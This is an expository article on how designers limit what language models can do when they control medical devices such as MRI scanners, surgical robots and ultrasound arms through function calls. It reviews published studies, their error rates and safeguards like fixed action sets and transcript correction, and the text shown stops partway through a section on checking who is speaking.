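# Restricting what a language model can do when it controls medical devices through function calls

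## How a language model comes to control a medical device

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of writing, that generates text by continuing whatever it receives, one small piece (a token) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Since 2023, researchers have also connected language models to medical equipment, including MRI scanners, surgical robots and operating-room lights. A clinician speaks or types an ordinary sentence, and the model turns it into a short structured instruction that other software can carry out on the device.

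A language model lets clinicians control a device without a free hand or a list of memorised phrases. But the model can produce a wrong instruction as fluently as a right one, and the instruction may move a table with a patient on it or change the gas that a patient breathes. Designers therefore restrict what the model's output can do.

### Why clinicians want hands-free control

Surgeons must keep their hands sterile during an operation. Most control panels are not sterile, so to adjust a device the surgeon usually has to ask a circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile field. Zhou (2026), in *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms*, lists the resulting delay among the reasons for voice control. Zargham, Reinschluessel and colleagues (2025), in *Using Gesture and Speech to Control Surgical Lighting Systems*, watched one open liver operation of about 81 minutes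 and counted 21 adjustments to the surgical lights alone. Assistants made most of them, but surgical work stopped while the lead surgeon adjusted a light.

In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console with both hands on the controls and both eyes on the video, and has to turn to another screen to look up a CT image. Park, Gu and colleagues (2025) set out to solve this problem in *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control*. A physician guiding a needle inside an MRI scanner cannot reach the scanner's controls and has to call instructions to a technologist in another room, as Chen, Gutt and colleagues (2025) describe in *Proof of concept for voice based MRI scanner control*. A C-arm, the X-ray machine that surgeons use for live images, takes time to position by hand. Jung, Arrabi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Skeletal Landmark Localization towards Agentic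 C-Arm Control*, point to emergency stroke treatment at night, when less experienced staff may be operating the machine and slow positioning delays treatment and exposes the patient to extra radiation.

### Voice control with a fixed vocabulary

Voice control in surgery is about thirty years old. Computer Motion's AESOP was a robotic arm that held the laparoscope, the camera a surgeon inserts through a small cut. Its voice-controlled version received US clearance on May 3, 1996, according to The Gray Sheet's *Computer Motion plans third quarter launch for voice-controlled surgical robot*. Surgeons steered such cameras with single words like "up", "down", "in" and "out".

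In *Voice vs foot pedal interfaces for control of the AESOP robot* (1998), Allaf, Jackman and colleagues asked five surgeons to steer the robot's camera around four targets in a training box, with no patient involved. The system first had to learn each surgeon's voice, so the surgeon repeated 23 words six times each and the software stored the result on a personal card. The course took 97 seconds by voice and 43 by foot pedal, and the recogniser missed or mistook a word about five times per run. Surgeons overshot a target 1.4 times per run by voice and 3.2 times by pedal. Allaf and colleagues thought voice might have reduced overshooting because one voice mode moved the camera only a small step per word.

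HERMES, from the same company, extended voice control to the camera settings, the light source, the printer, the telephone and the insufflator, the pump that inflates the abdomen with gas. Luketich, Fernando and colleagues (2002) tested it in a randomised trial on 30 patients having keyhole surgery for acid reflux, using HERMES for half of them. Requests to the nurse fell from 15.3 to 0.33 per operation. The nurse saved only about four minutes, which Luketich and colleagues did not consider a practical gain, but surgeons and nurses both strongly preferred the system. Computer Motion paid for the study.

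Later products dropped the voice training, and by 2013 *Integrated operation systems and voice recognition in minimally invasive surgery* (Perrakis, Hohenberger and Horbach) was comparing systems that worked for any speaker. Removing the need for a fixed vocabulary was harder. *Expert Evaluation of a Spoken Dialogue System in a Clinical Operating Room* (Miehle, Gerstenlauer and colleagues, 2018) presented IDACO, an assistant that controlled 18 devices in an experimental operating room. The surgeon could talk normally to the staff while IDACO picked out keywords. Once it had heard "scalpel", "Backhaus clip" twice and "Veress needle", it asked whether to start the gas and waited for a yes. This worked because the developers had scripted one operation, gallbladder removal, step by step, and any other operation would have needed its own script. The surgeons who tried IDACO also disliked its silence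 between questions, because they could not tell what it had understood.

So users gave up either free wording or the ability to use the system for more than one procedure. In return, they got a system limited to a fixed list of instructions. A recogniser with 23 words can confuse "up" with "down", but it cannot produce an instruction outside its list. A language model accepts almost any phrasing in several languages, so its designers have to restore the fixed list between the model and the device.

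### Function calling

A language model usually controls a medical device through function calling. Suppose a clinician standing by a ventilator says, "Set the inspired oxygen to 45 percent." A developer has already written a machine-readable description, called a schema, of every function the model can call. The schema for this function contains its name, `set_fio2`, a sentence about its purpose, and its arguments, which are an identifier for the ventilator and a number from 21 to 100. FiO2 is the standard abbreviation for the fraction of oxygen in the gas a patient inhales, and ordinary air is 21 percent oxygen. The complete list of functions is called the action set.

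Speech recognition turns the sound into text. The program sends this text to the model together with the schemas, and the model generates something like this:

```
{"name": "set_fio2",
 "arguments": {"device_id": "ventilator-1", "value": 45}}
```

A separate program reads those two lines, looks up the named function and runs its code. That code sends the ventilator an instruction in a form it accepts. The program can then return the outcome to the model as more text, and the model can generate a spoken reply or another call.

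The command is what the clinician says, the function call (or call) is the structured text that the model generates, and the device operation is what the ventilator does. The model can generate a wrong call from a correct command, and even a correct call may not lead to a device operation.

That last possibility exists because the model only writes text, and the software that receives the text determines its effect on the ventilator. In *ChatGPT-Enabled daVinci Surgical Robot Prototype* (2023), engineers at Wayne State University had the model answer with a two-letter code, such as "TR" for tracking the right-hand tool. Ordinary code checked the answer against a list and replaced anything else with "NV", for "not valid", so a paragraph of advice would not have moved the robot.

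Two recent systems differ widely in how directly a model's output controls a device. Zhou's operating-room software begins carrying out tasks as soon as the model has finished listing them, so a light can change while the model is still generating the sentence about it for the surgeon. The software in Gerlach and Fischer's *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) responds to a request for 45 percent oxygen with a record that the value is acceptable, that a human has to approve it, and that nothing has happened to the ventilator.

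Their gateway is named after two standards. Many devices use their maker's own control protocol, so a program written for one ventilator may not work with another. IEEE 11073 Service-Oriented Device Connectivity (SDC) gives medical devices a shared way to connect. An SDC device publishes a structured description of its parts, measurements, alarms and available operations. Other equipment on the network can find the device, read the description and request an operation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) similarly lets an AI application find out which data it can read and which functions it can call, regardless of who wrote them. Neither standard specifies what a language model should be allowed to do to a patient's ventilator. SDC's designers expected predictable machine-to-machine traffic, and MCP contains no medical rules, so whoever connects the two has to add the restrictions.

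### Five ways a command can go wrong

The simplest failure is a misheard command. Speech recognisers have a limited medical vocabulary, and Park and colleagues had to add a rule that changed "city" back to "CT". Noise causes more errors, and an MRI room is loudest during a scan, when someone may need to say "stop". Errors in numbers are particularly hard to catch. If "forty-five" becomes "thirty-five", the command the model receives is still sensible and contains no obvious sign of a mistake.

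The model can also misunderstand a command that arrives intact. In Park and colleagues' system, "zoom in" could refer to either the CT images or the 3D model of the lungs. The da Vinci prototype, when asked to track a tool, sometimes produced the code for keeping the tool in view instead.

A malformed call does not match the schema. It may omit the ventilator's identifier, or contain an explanation where the program expects a function name. Gerlach and Fischer found that models could give a plausible answer in prose and still fail to supply the machine-readable result the task required. This is the easiest failure to contain because software can reject such calls, but the clinician is then left with a device that has not responded.

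A command is out of scope when no function in the action set can properly carry it out. If the developer supplied a function for oxygen but none for breathing rate, the model should decline a command to "raise the breathing rate". The danger is that it may call the closest available function instead. Some speech in an operating room is not meant for a device, and Zhou's system has a separate classifier that discards small talk and noise before they reach the main model.

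The hardest case is a valid call that is wrong for this patient at this moment. A setting of 45 percent passes the range check because it lies between 21 and 100, but the patient may need 80 percent, or the clinician may have meant the ventilator at the next bed. Neither mistake is visible in the text of the call. Software with access to the device's current state can catch some of these errors, but Gerlach and Fischer explicitly exclude clinical appropriateness from their gateway's guarantees, so that judgment stays with the clinician.

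### Which devices researchers have tried

In *Scan-do Attitude* (2025), Kang, Vorberg and colleagues used a language model to edit the protocols that tell a CT scanner how to perform a scan. The University of Florida's *Voice-Controlled Fluoroscopy C-Arm Simulator with LLM Natural Language Control* (2026) lets trainees move a virtual C-arm by voice in a web browser and can preview each movement before making it. With *VoiceGuard* (2026), a patient in a wheelchair can ask an attached robotic arm to do a whole task instead of steering each movement.

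| Device | Work | What the tests used |
|---|---|---|
| MRI scanner | Chen and colleagues | A real scanner, with one physician from the research team speaking |
| Surgical robot camera | *ChatGPT-Enabled daVinci Surgical Robot Prototype* | A real da Vinci robot in a laboratory |
| Wheelchair-mounted arm | *VoiceGuard* | A real arm and a fixed tray, with laboratory members as users |
| Operating-room equipment | Zhou | A laboratory prototype; the published speeds are estimates |
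| Patient-data display | Park and colleagues | Clips of surgical video |
| CT scan protocols | Kang and colleagues | Protocol files |
| C-arm | Jung and colleagues; University of Florida | Simulated X-ray images; a simulator |
| Ventilator and patient monitor | Gerlach and Fischer | Simulated devices |

None of these tests used a language model to control a device during a patient's treatment, whereas surgeons were using HERMES in routine operations more than twenty years ago. The tests on real hardware were also narrow. The da Vinci prototype responded correctly to 94.2% of 275 spoken sentences, but these were only eleven commands, repeated 25 times each. This shows that the chain from speech to robot works, but gives little evidence of how well it would work for a surgeon who words commands differently.

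Chris Fryer, chief technology officer of the surgical-robot company CMR Surgical, told Medical Device Network that the company was discussing language models but not using them in its robotic surgery. In *Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems*, Aghaee and Shaker (2026) reviewed 118 publications from medicine, industry and other fields. They judged that letting these models take part directly in control was the riskiest and least mature way to use them. In the more reliable designs they found, the model interprets language and conventional software controls the machine.

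## Turning a device's programming interface into a fixed set of actions

Many medical devices have a programming interface, a collection of functions that the manufacturer lets outside software call. Siemens sells one for its MRI scanners called Access-I. A program on a laptop can use it to start a scan, read the position of the patient table or change the size of the imaged area. To connect a language model, a developer writes wrappers, new functions that each call one or more of the vendor functions, and gives each wrapper a schema. The wrappers make up the action set, so the model cannot call any vendor function that the developer leaves out.

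Chen and colleagues, at Hannover Medical School, wrapped 22 Access-I functions in this way, producing 14 functions that the model could call and three state readers. The state readers report the progress of the scan, the position of the table, and whether the program has control of the scanner.

### Which functions to wrap

The Hannover team based its functions on what physicians do during needle procedures. An earlier survey of radiologists had found that they most often started and stopped sequences and shifted the image plane. (A sequence is the programmed series of radio pulses and magnetic-field changes that produces an MRI image.) The team added table movement based on a published account of liver tumour treatment, in which the physician moves the patient out of the scanner for preparation and back in to watch the needle. The resulting seven interactions were starting, stopping, pausing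 and continuing a sequence, setting the field of view, positioning the image slices, and moving the table. The 14 functions cover these and a few supporting steps, such as opening a prepared sequence.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, general security guidance for language models from the software-security organisation OWASP, also advises developers to give a model only the functions its task requires and to avoid open-ended ones, such as a function that runs any command on the computer. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's next ranking of language-model risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

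Some MRI work needs open-ended functions. In *A closed-loop agentic research environment for MRI development within Siemens IDEA platform* (2026), language-model agents write and debug code for new sequences, test them in simulation and use feedback from the scanner, while researchers guide and review the work. A fixed set of actions would not suit this work because its purpose is to produce sequences that do not exist yet. During a patient's procedure, however, the same freedom would leave nobody able to predict what the scanner might do.

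In other cases the vendor offers no suitable interface to wrap. Kang and colleagues had no unified programming interface for CT scanners, so their model edited the scanner's protocol files directly. GPT-4o, the best model they tried, produced files that the scanner's software could open in 83% of cases and made exactly the intended change in 52%. In one example, a technologist asked for the planning image to be taken from the side instead of the front, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, planned to change the table's direction of travel from "head to feet" to "lateral". A function that set only the viewing angle could not have changed the table's direction. Kang and colleagues had a person review each plan, and they name proper device interfaces as a next step.

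### How much each function can do

Three of the 14 MRI functions are read-only. They return the field of view, the slice position and the list of available sequences. A mistaken reading can mislead the physician but cannot move the table. If reading and writing are separate functions, software can run the read functions immediately and ask for approval before running the write functions.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets developers label a function as read-only, destructive, or safe to repeat, and treats an unlabeled function as potentially destructive and not read-only. But the project calls these labels hints, and a server can label a function read-only and still have it delete files. The code itself therefore has to separate reading from writing. A function that reads from a scanner should not call any vendor function that changes anything.

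Whether a function is safe to repeat depends largely on whether it takes absolute or relative values. If the laptop sends a table movement, receives no reply and sends it again, "go to position 450" still leaves the table at 450, but "go 50 outwards" moves the patient twice as far as intended. Relative values are closer to how people talk, though, and converting "a little further out" to an absolute value requires the table's current position. Chen and colleagues tested both versions of their table function with 25 commands each. The model completed 84% with relative values and 76% with absolute ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Chen and colleagues made relative values the default and let the user switch to absolute ones.

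Developers must also decide how much each function should do. Erdur et al. (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis*, describe two approaches: bundle several operations into one function for reliability, or offer small single-step functions and let the model combine them. They chose small functions, partly because these test the model's planning more rigorously. Their agent analysed stored brain images, where a mistaken step wastes some computing time. On a scanner with a patient inside, the model could move something wrongly at each step left to it, which favours bundling.

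The action set can change during a procedure. Since the schemas go to the model with each request, the program can leave out `continueSequence` unless a sequence is paused, and leave out `moveTable` while one is running. Chen and colleagues instead relied on the model to act appropriately, given the scanner's condition as supplied by their state readers. They report, for example, that it refused to move the table beyond its limit. That refusal depended on how the model interpreted the situation, so a different phrasing or a different model might not produce it.

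Their set also includes `requestControl`, which the program calls to request control of the scanner. A stricter design would leave this function to a person at the console, so the model could operate the scanner only after someone had handed over control.

### Testing the MRI scanner's action set

In the full Hannover system, the physician speaks into a Bluetooth headset and includes a wake-up word. Software detects the speech, removes scanner noise with a program made for separating vocals from music, and transcribes what the physician said. One language model corrects likely transcription errors, such as "bit sequence" for "beat sequence", a Siemens sequence for following a needle. Two more summarise the task and fetch a short guidance document about it. The main model receives all this and generates a function call, which the laptop passes to Access-I. A synthetic voice then reports the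 result.

Chen and colleagues first tested the action set without speech. They defined 21 tasks, had GPT-4 write 25 phrasings of each, and typed these into the system, which was connected to a simulator of the scanner interface. They switched off the step in which the physician approves each action. They compared a January 2024 version of GPT-4 with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, both far behind current models. For the spoken tests, the physician tried five of the phrasings for each of 18 tasks on a real scanner.

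| Task | GPT-4, typed | GPT-4 with guidance documents, typed | GPT-4o with guidance documents, typed | GPT-4o with guidance documents, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set slices to given coordinates | 100% | 100% | not run | 5 of 5 |
| Move slices by a distance | 8% | 80% | 94.7% | 4 of 5 |
| Move table to a given position | 96% | 100% | not run | 4 of 5 |
| Move table "a little out" | 44% | 84% | 100% | 5 of 5 |
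| Open the needle-tracking sequence | 100% | 100% | not run | 4 of 5 |
| Start an open sequence | 96% | 100% | not run | 5 of 5 |
| Stop a sequence | 100% | 100% | not run | 3 of 5 |
| Pause a sequence | 100% | 100% | not run | 5 of 5 |
| Give back control of the scanner | 100% | 100% | not run | 4 of 5 |
| Twelve other tasks | 96–100% | 100% | not run | 45 of 45 (nine tasks) |
| Average | 92.4% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 93.3% |

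The 99.7% average combines results from two models. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4o only on the tasks that GPT-4 had found difficult and carried over GPT-4's perfect scores for the rest. They also judged only the outcome, so a run still counted as a success if the model needlessly closed and reopened a sequence before starting it. And because GPT-4 wrote the test phrasings, they may be tidier than what a physician would say while holding a needle.

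Most of the tasks require little more than choosing the right function, but moving the slices also requires spatial reasoning. The action set has one function that reads the slice position as three coordinates and another that writes three new ones. For "move the slices 10 millimetres towards the head", the model has to read the position, work out which coordinate changes and in which direction, calculate the new value and write the result. With guidance documents, GPT-4 completed every movement along one axis, 76% of those along two and 56% of those along three. GPT-4o completed every movement along one or two axes and 84% of those along three.

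In earlier trials with GPT-4, about 80% of the failed attempts moved the slices in the opposite direction. Wrong axes and wrong distances each appeared in about 20%. A schema that requires three numbers would accept nearly all of these mistakes, since minus 10 is as valid as plus 10. Chen and colleagues recommend moving along one axis at a time.

Another remedy is to keep coordinates away from the language model. *From Scanning Guidelines to Action* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an ultrasound robot for which the language model names an organ and gives the start and end of the scan relative to anatomical landmarks. Other software fits a skeleton model to camera images of the patient and calculates the path. This prevents the language model from confusing plus and minus signs in coordinates, though it can still name the wrong landmark.

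#### Spoken commands and delays

Voice control succeeded for 84 of the 90 commands, although about one in four transcribed words was wrong even after the spelling correction. Only three of the five commands to stop a sequence worked, and five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate reliably (the 95% confidence interval is 15% to 95%). The physician gave only the "stop" and "pause" commands while the scanner was making its full noise, and "pause" worked every time. Voice control failed on a second scanner with a stronger magnet because the noise and the magnetic field degraded the sound too much.

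The "stop" failures occurred because the physician's command did not reach the model intact, a problem that a good list of functions cannot fix. The action set contained `stopSequence`, and the model chose it for all 25 typed commands.

The complete system took about 10.5 seconds to respond to a command that needed one function. Speech processing accounted for about 2 seconds, the language models for 6.8 and the spoken reply for 1.7. Fetching the guidance document alone took 4.2 seconds. Without that step and the noise removal, the delay fell to about 5 seconds. Smaller functions make it longer, because the main model runs once before each function and once more at the end:

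delay of the main model = (n + 1) × time per run + running time of the functions

Here n is the number of functions the command needs, and one run of GPT-4o took about 0.8 seconds. A command that needs three functions therefore takes at least 3.2 seconds at this stage, compared with 1.6 for a command that needs one.

Guidance documents greatly improved scores for slice and table movements but not for stopping a sequence, which already scored 100% without them. Chen and colleagues conclude that a system should fetch documents only for the tasks that benefit. This would shorten the wait for "stop" by about four seconds, though several seconds would remain.

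### A table movement that the vendor did not offer

Access-I has no function for moving the patient table directly. Chen and colleagues found a way to get the movement from other functions. When the scanner is in its "fix" positioning mode and a program has set a target position, starting a sequence sends the table there. Their `moveTable` function therefore does four things:

1. It switches the scanner to "fix" mode.
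2. It sets the target position.
3. It starts a dummy sequence, whose only purpose is to trigger the movement.
4. It returns the scanner to its previous mode.

The wrapper hides these steps from the model and exposes only a function that moves the table. This prevents the model from running the steps in the wrong order, but it also gives the model a capability that no single vendor function provides, and the only one in the set that physically moves the patient. Siemens may have left out direct table control for safety reasons or because few customers wanted it. Either way, the wrapper's developers can't assume that Siemens has considered the risks of moving the table by remote command.

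The four steps can also fail partway through. If the connection dropped after the third step, the scanner could remain in "fix" mode with an old target position, and the next ordinary sequence might move the table unexpectedly. A careful wrapper would check the mode before every start and restore it after an error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system reports only whether its function calls succeeded, and that the user has to judge whether the scanner did what was intended.

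Reviewing functions one at a time can miss what they do in combination. Someone reading through the vendor's list this way would see a mode setting, a number and a command to start imaging, none of which looks like table control. If the team had left out `moveTable` but given the model those three as separate functions, the model could in principle have combined them to produce the same movement. The Model Context Protocol project makes a similar point about data theft, explaining that the risk of a function that searches email depends on the other functions available in the same session.

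Access-I works only with Siemens equipment. Chen and colleagues estimate that writing and validating the wrappers for another manufacturer's scanner would take one to two weeks. Someone would also have to repeat this analysis of combinations, because another vendor's functions may have different side effects.

### Linking functions to one another

An action set can also record how its functions depend on each other. *USPilot* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes an ultrasound robot with 21 functions arranged as a graph. Each function is a point in the graph, and 24 links show which functions lead to which.

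When someone speaks to the robot, USPilot first classifies the sentence as a medical question or a command. For a command, a language model breaks the task into smaller steps. A graph neural network, a type of model that works on linked items, then selects the functions that match those steps. The language model puts the selected functions in order, and the robot executes them. The robot has a force sensor on the arm that holds the probe, and it follows predefined scanning paths, so the language model never generates a movement.

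The graph narrows the choice of functions, but a language model still sets their order, which proved harder than selecting them. On three public collections of non-medical tasks, USPilot scored between 89 and 97 out of 100 for selecting the right functions, but it got the whole task right in only 55% to 79% of cases.

In written tests on ultrasound commands, USPilot planned 85% to 100% of direct requests correctly for the seven body parts in its training data, but only 37.5% for the bladder, which was not in that data. Chen, Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model applying what it had learned about the kidney. The model could therefore plan a familiar scan in the wrong place, although it did not invent a new scan for the unfamiliar organ.

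On the real robot, all 20 scans of the carotid artery and the liver succeeded, as did all five requests to interrupt. Requests to press less firmly succeeded three times out of five. When a patient complained of discomfort, the system tended to stop the scan instead of reducing the force. That mistake is fairly harmless, but the same set contains a function for increasing the force, and choosing it would have hurt the patient. Developers can't prevent every mix-up, but they can check which functions a model is likely to confuse and what would happen if it did.

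Bi and colleagues let the model choose the order of actions instead of using a graph. Their robot has five functions, for planning a path, moving, improving the probe's contact with the skin, speaking to the patient and refining the path. Guided by written scanning instructions, the model picks each function after seeing the result of the last, and it can repeat a step when the image is poor. Additional training raised a small model's accuracy from 65% to 90% of steps, judged against a larger model's answers. In tests on three volunteers, every spine and kidney scan succeeded and one gallbladder scan failed. Choosing the order freely lets the robot adapt to the patient, but one step in ten is still wrong, so the software that executes the steps has to catch the errors that matter.

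### The same functions with and without a language model

In *LLMs Enable Context-Aware Augmented Reality in Surgical Navigation* (July 2025), Javaheri, Ghamarnejad and colleagues compared an assistant with and without a language model, keeping its functions the same. The assistant, built for pancreatic surgery, runs on a headset that overlays a 3D model of the patient's blood vessels and tumour on the surgeon's view. Its functions show or hide structures, scroll through CT images and open the patient's history.

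Both versions used the same speech recogniser. One responded to 34 fixed keywords, such as "tumor" or "portal vein". The other sent the surgeon's sentence to GPT-3.5 and instructed it to return only functions from a list of executable ones. The prompt also contained the names of the structures, the distances between them, the patient's diagnosis, surgical guidelines and a few examples. Software checked the format of the answer before running the functions.

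Nine experienced surgeons tried both versions on a manikin, with about half starting with each. The error rate was 27% with keywords and 6% with the language model. The surgeons were faster with the model in all six tasks and reported less mental effort. They also rated its overall usability higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The model saved the most time in the last two tasks, in which the surgeon had to decide which structures the tumour had invaded and which to remove. Surgeons using keywords worked this out themselves and then named each structure. One surgeon using the model asked it to show what should be resected, and GPT-3.5 called several display functions at once to show the tumour and the affected vessels. Part of the speed advantage therefore comes from the model making the surgical judgement. The study offers limited evidence on whether that judgement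 was right, because a task ended when the surgeon confirmed that the display was accurate.

Choosing which veins to show amounts to advising the surgeon where to cut, even though a function that shows a vein seems harmless. The list of functions does not limit that advice, so a single permitted call can hide the one vessel the surgeon needs to see.

The set also had a reset function, which the model could call when the surgeon corrected it. The software then stored the correction as a new example and restarted the conversation with that example in the prompt. Unlike the other functions, reset changes how the model responds to later commands. A wrong correction, or a right one that the recogniser transcribed incorrectly, would stay in the prompt.

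After the manikin study, Javaheri and colleagues used each version in one real pancreatic operation, with two surgeons from that study. Both versions worked without technical problems. One surgeon said that the language model saved time when a patient's unusual anatomy required many changes to the display. Another liked that colleagues could follow what he was doing when he spoke in full sentences. Two operations and a handful of interviews show that the assistant is usable in an operating room, but they provide little evidence about its safety.

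### Translating a written plan into robot code

LL-MAROCO, a robot for cutting facial bones, gives the model a larger role (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT-4 wrote plans for two complete procedures, and other software translated them into code for a robotic arm. The procedures were Le Fort I osteotomy, in which a surgeon cuts the upper jaw free so that it can be moved, and genioplasty, which reshapes the chin.

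A specialist first marks a safe position and the two ends of each cut on a CT reconstruction. ChatGPT-4 then has to write its plan one step at a time. Each step may contain at most one action, one object and one piece of positional information, each in brackets so that software can extract it. For the upper jaw, the model wrote an 11-step plan. The arm moves the saw from the safe position to the left side of the nose, switches it on, cuts to the left molars and switches it off. It then does the same on the right and returns to the safe position. After someone has approved the text, software turns it into robot commands. A separate neural network predicts the saw's path from the text and camera images. The surgeon still sets the final position of the bone by hand.

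Two senior surgeons rated ChatGPT-4's plans from three kinds of prompt, and the plans from prompts with moderate medical detail scored best. When the prompt described the operation at length, ChatGPT-4 sometimes treated a broad region of bone as a line to cut along.

Jiang and colleagues ran each procedure 200 times on resin skull models. The robot completed 174 of the jaw procedures (87%) and 184 of the chin procedures (92%). It followed its planned path to within 0.24 millimetres on average, and the path differed from a surgeon's by 1.46 millimetres. (The abstract gives these two figures the other way round.) The failures included collisions with the arm's surroundings, joint positions the arm could not reach, and runs that the software stopped because the robot had strayed more than 2 millimetres. Resin does not bleed or shift, and Jiang and colleagues note that the system cannot yet handle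 soft tissue.

The bracket format makes each step easy to read and translate, but a sequence of correctly formatted steps can still be unsafe. In the sample plan, the sixth step switches the saw off at the left molars, and the seventh moves it to the right side of the nose. If the model left out the sixth step, every remaining line would still have one action, one object and a marked position, but the robot would carry a running saw across the patient's face. A developer could prevent this with a single function that moves the saw to the start of a cut, switches it on, makes the cut and switches it off. The model would then choose only which cut to make and when.

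### What a fixed set rules out and what it permits

A fixed action set prevents the model from performing any device operation that its functions cannot produce, alone or in combination. The Hannover model cannot delete a patient's images or rewrite the code of a sequence, no matter what the physician says or how badly the model misunderstands it. The same limits apply to future models because the wrappers enforce them. Because the set has 14 functions, a team can also review each one for the harm it could do to a patient if called at the worst possible moment.

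For the MRI scanner, that review would identify several functions that could cause serious harm. `moveTable` could shift a patient who has a needle in the liver. `stopSequence` could cut off the live image while the physician is advancing the needle, and `setSlicePositionPcs` could show a plane next to the needle, making the tip appear to be in the wrong place. Removing these functions would defeat the purpose of the system.

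A shorter list can't solve this, but developers can make the functions less dangerous. The table function could accept only small movements, and the slice function could take a named direction instead of three coordinates. Even then, the model could generate a valid call for a 10-millimetre movement towards the head when the physician had said "feet".

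## Catching misheard and ambiguous commands

Before the model can choose a function, software has to detect a spoken command, transcribe it and correct any words that look wrong. Some systems also check who is speaking and whether the command has only one reasonable meaning. An error at any of these steps can lead to a valid function call for an action the clinician didn't request.

### From sound to text

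Much of the talk in an operating room has nothing to do with the equipment, so many voice systems wait for a wake word. Park and colleagues' Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent listens for "davinci". It recognised the word in 266 of 300 attempts, taking 1.97 seconds on average. In most of the other 34, it misrecognised the word as something similar, such as "David" or "dubbing". To test for false activations, they left the system listening for an hour and spoke a sentence such as "Prepare the stapler" every four minutes. None of the 15 sentences activated it, though this is weak evidence that it would stay inactive in a room where several people talk for hours.

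After the wake word, the system records until it detects four seconds of silence. Zhou's operating-room software instead uses a language model to classify the transcribed words. The model receives the last five exchanges and can output only 0, for chatter or noise, or 2, for a medical command. Zhou left out the usual middle category, for unfinished sentences, because it is subjective. The software may therefore act on the first half of a command if the surgeon pauses mid-sentence. Zhou reports no accuracy for this filter.

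Removing background noise before transcription can make speech recognition less accurate. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) added hospital noise, beeps and hiss to 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, then ran them through four speech recognisers with and without a noise-reduction program. Noise reduction raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points. In loud background noise, OpenAI's Whisper got about 9% of words wrong without noise reduction and 26% with it. Chondhekar and colleagues suggest that modern recognisers have already learned to handle noise, and that cleaning a recording for human ears removes details they need. The study tested only one noise-reduction program and no MRI noise, so developers need to make the same comparison with their own device.

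More accurate speech recognition can also be slower. *A Natural Language Interface To The Da Vinci Surgical Robot* (Elazzazi, 2022) compared two recognisers on a small set of practised phrases. The online one was more than 94% accurate but took over 1.5 seconds, while the local one was 86% accurate and took 0.6 seconds.

### Correcting the transcript

Most transcription errors in Park and colleagues' tests replaced a medical term with an everyday word that sounds like it. "Lung" became "long", for example, and "coronal", the name of one plane of a CT image, became "corona". Their system sends each transcript to Gemma 3, a language model from Google, to correct it and judge whether it is a valid command. The prompt contains three things:

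- descriptions of what the surgeon can control, which are the patient's records, the CT images and a 3D model of the lungs
- correction rules, such as replacing "city" with "CT"
- the last three corrected commands and the part of the system that handled each one

The recent commands help with ambiguous wording such as "zoom in", which probably means the CT images if the surgeon has just said "show the CT views". If Gemma classifies the command as valid, the system then chooses a function. Otherwise it returns to listening.

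Park and colleagues tested the system with 240 commands. Every step, including transcription, was correct for 65.8% of them. The success rate was 89.2% when they also counted commands in which a later step made up for an earlier error, and 95.8% when the speaker could also repeat a rejected command up to three times. In one of the remaining failures, the system took "Could you reduce coronal image?" as a request to move to another slice rather than to zoom out. Park and colleagues describe only one set of commands and refined their prompts by studying failures, so the scores may be higher than a new surgeon would get.

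These results are a good argument for automatic correction, which fixed 56 commands that the surgeon might otherwise have had to repeat. A command also doesn't need a perfect transcript. In Chen and colleagues' MRI tests, most spoken commands succeeded despite many wrongly transcribed words.

But a corrector that recovers valid commands from garbled text can also produce one from input that contains none. When Park and colleagues' system receives no command, Gemma rewrites the empty input as "Select agent", and the system restores its previous state. This keeps a display steady from one video clip to the next, but it could make a moving device repeat its last movement. Gemma also accepted 3 of 15 commands that the system could not carry out. One was a request for the current carbon dioxide pressure, which was not in the records. In such cases the system either kept showing the information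 already on display or hid it, and a surgeon could mistake old information for the answer.

Correction can also damage a transcript that was right. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, correct medical dictation that Whisper had transcribed. Working from the text alone, it introduced an error into 13.8% of the transcripts that had none. When it also received the audio, the figure fell to 6.9%. Some of these errors were only differences in spelling. Gemini also corrected its own transcripts of the same dictation, and it introduced errors into 12.8% of the correct ones from text alone and 2.3% with the audio. In the examples below, the first two rows start from Gemini's own transcripts and the last two from Whisper's:

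| What the speaker said | Before correction | Corrected from text alone | Corrected with audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss of hair | loss of hair | loss of hearing | loss of hair |
| Forxiga | forxa | forxiga | forxa |
| seizure | see you soon | see you soon | seizure |
| oxiconazole | oxyconosol | oxycontin | oxiconazole |

The last row is the most worrying because the correction replaced an obvious error with a plausible one. Software could have caught "oxyconosol" because no such drug exists, but oxiconazole and OxyContin are both real drugs. The first treats fungal infections, and the second is an opioid. The second row shows the opposite risk, since the audio led the model to keep a misspelling it had fixed from text alone. The instructions in the two conditions also differed, so the audio may not explain all of the improvement. A second model, Voxtral, rarely edited its own transcripts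 from text alone, and adding the audio did not consistently reduce the damage.

Developers can limit what a corrector may change. The method in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) looks for errors before correcting anything and verifies the answer afterwards. Zhou's software compares the sounds of a transcribed word with those of known medical terms and requires a similarity of at least 0.85. The software can still confuse two terms that sound alike, but it cannot turn noise into a whole command. For a device that moves a patient, it would be safer to correct only known confusions such as "city" and ask the clinician about everything else.

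### Checking who is speaking

Using recent commands to interpret "zoom in" works best when one person gives all the commands. If an assistant asks for the 3D model between two of the surgeon's commands, the surgeon's next "zoom in" may enlarge the wrong image.

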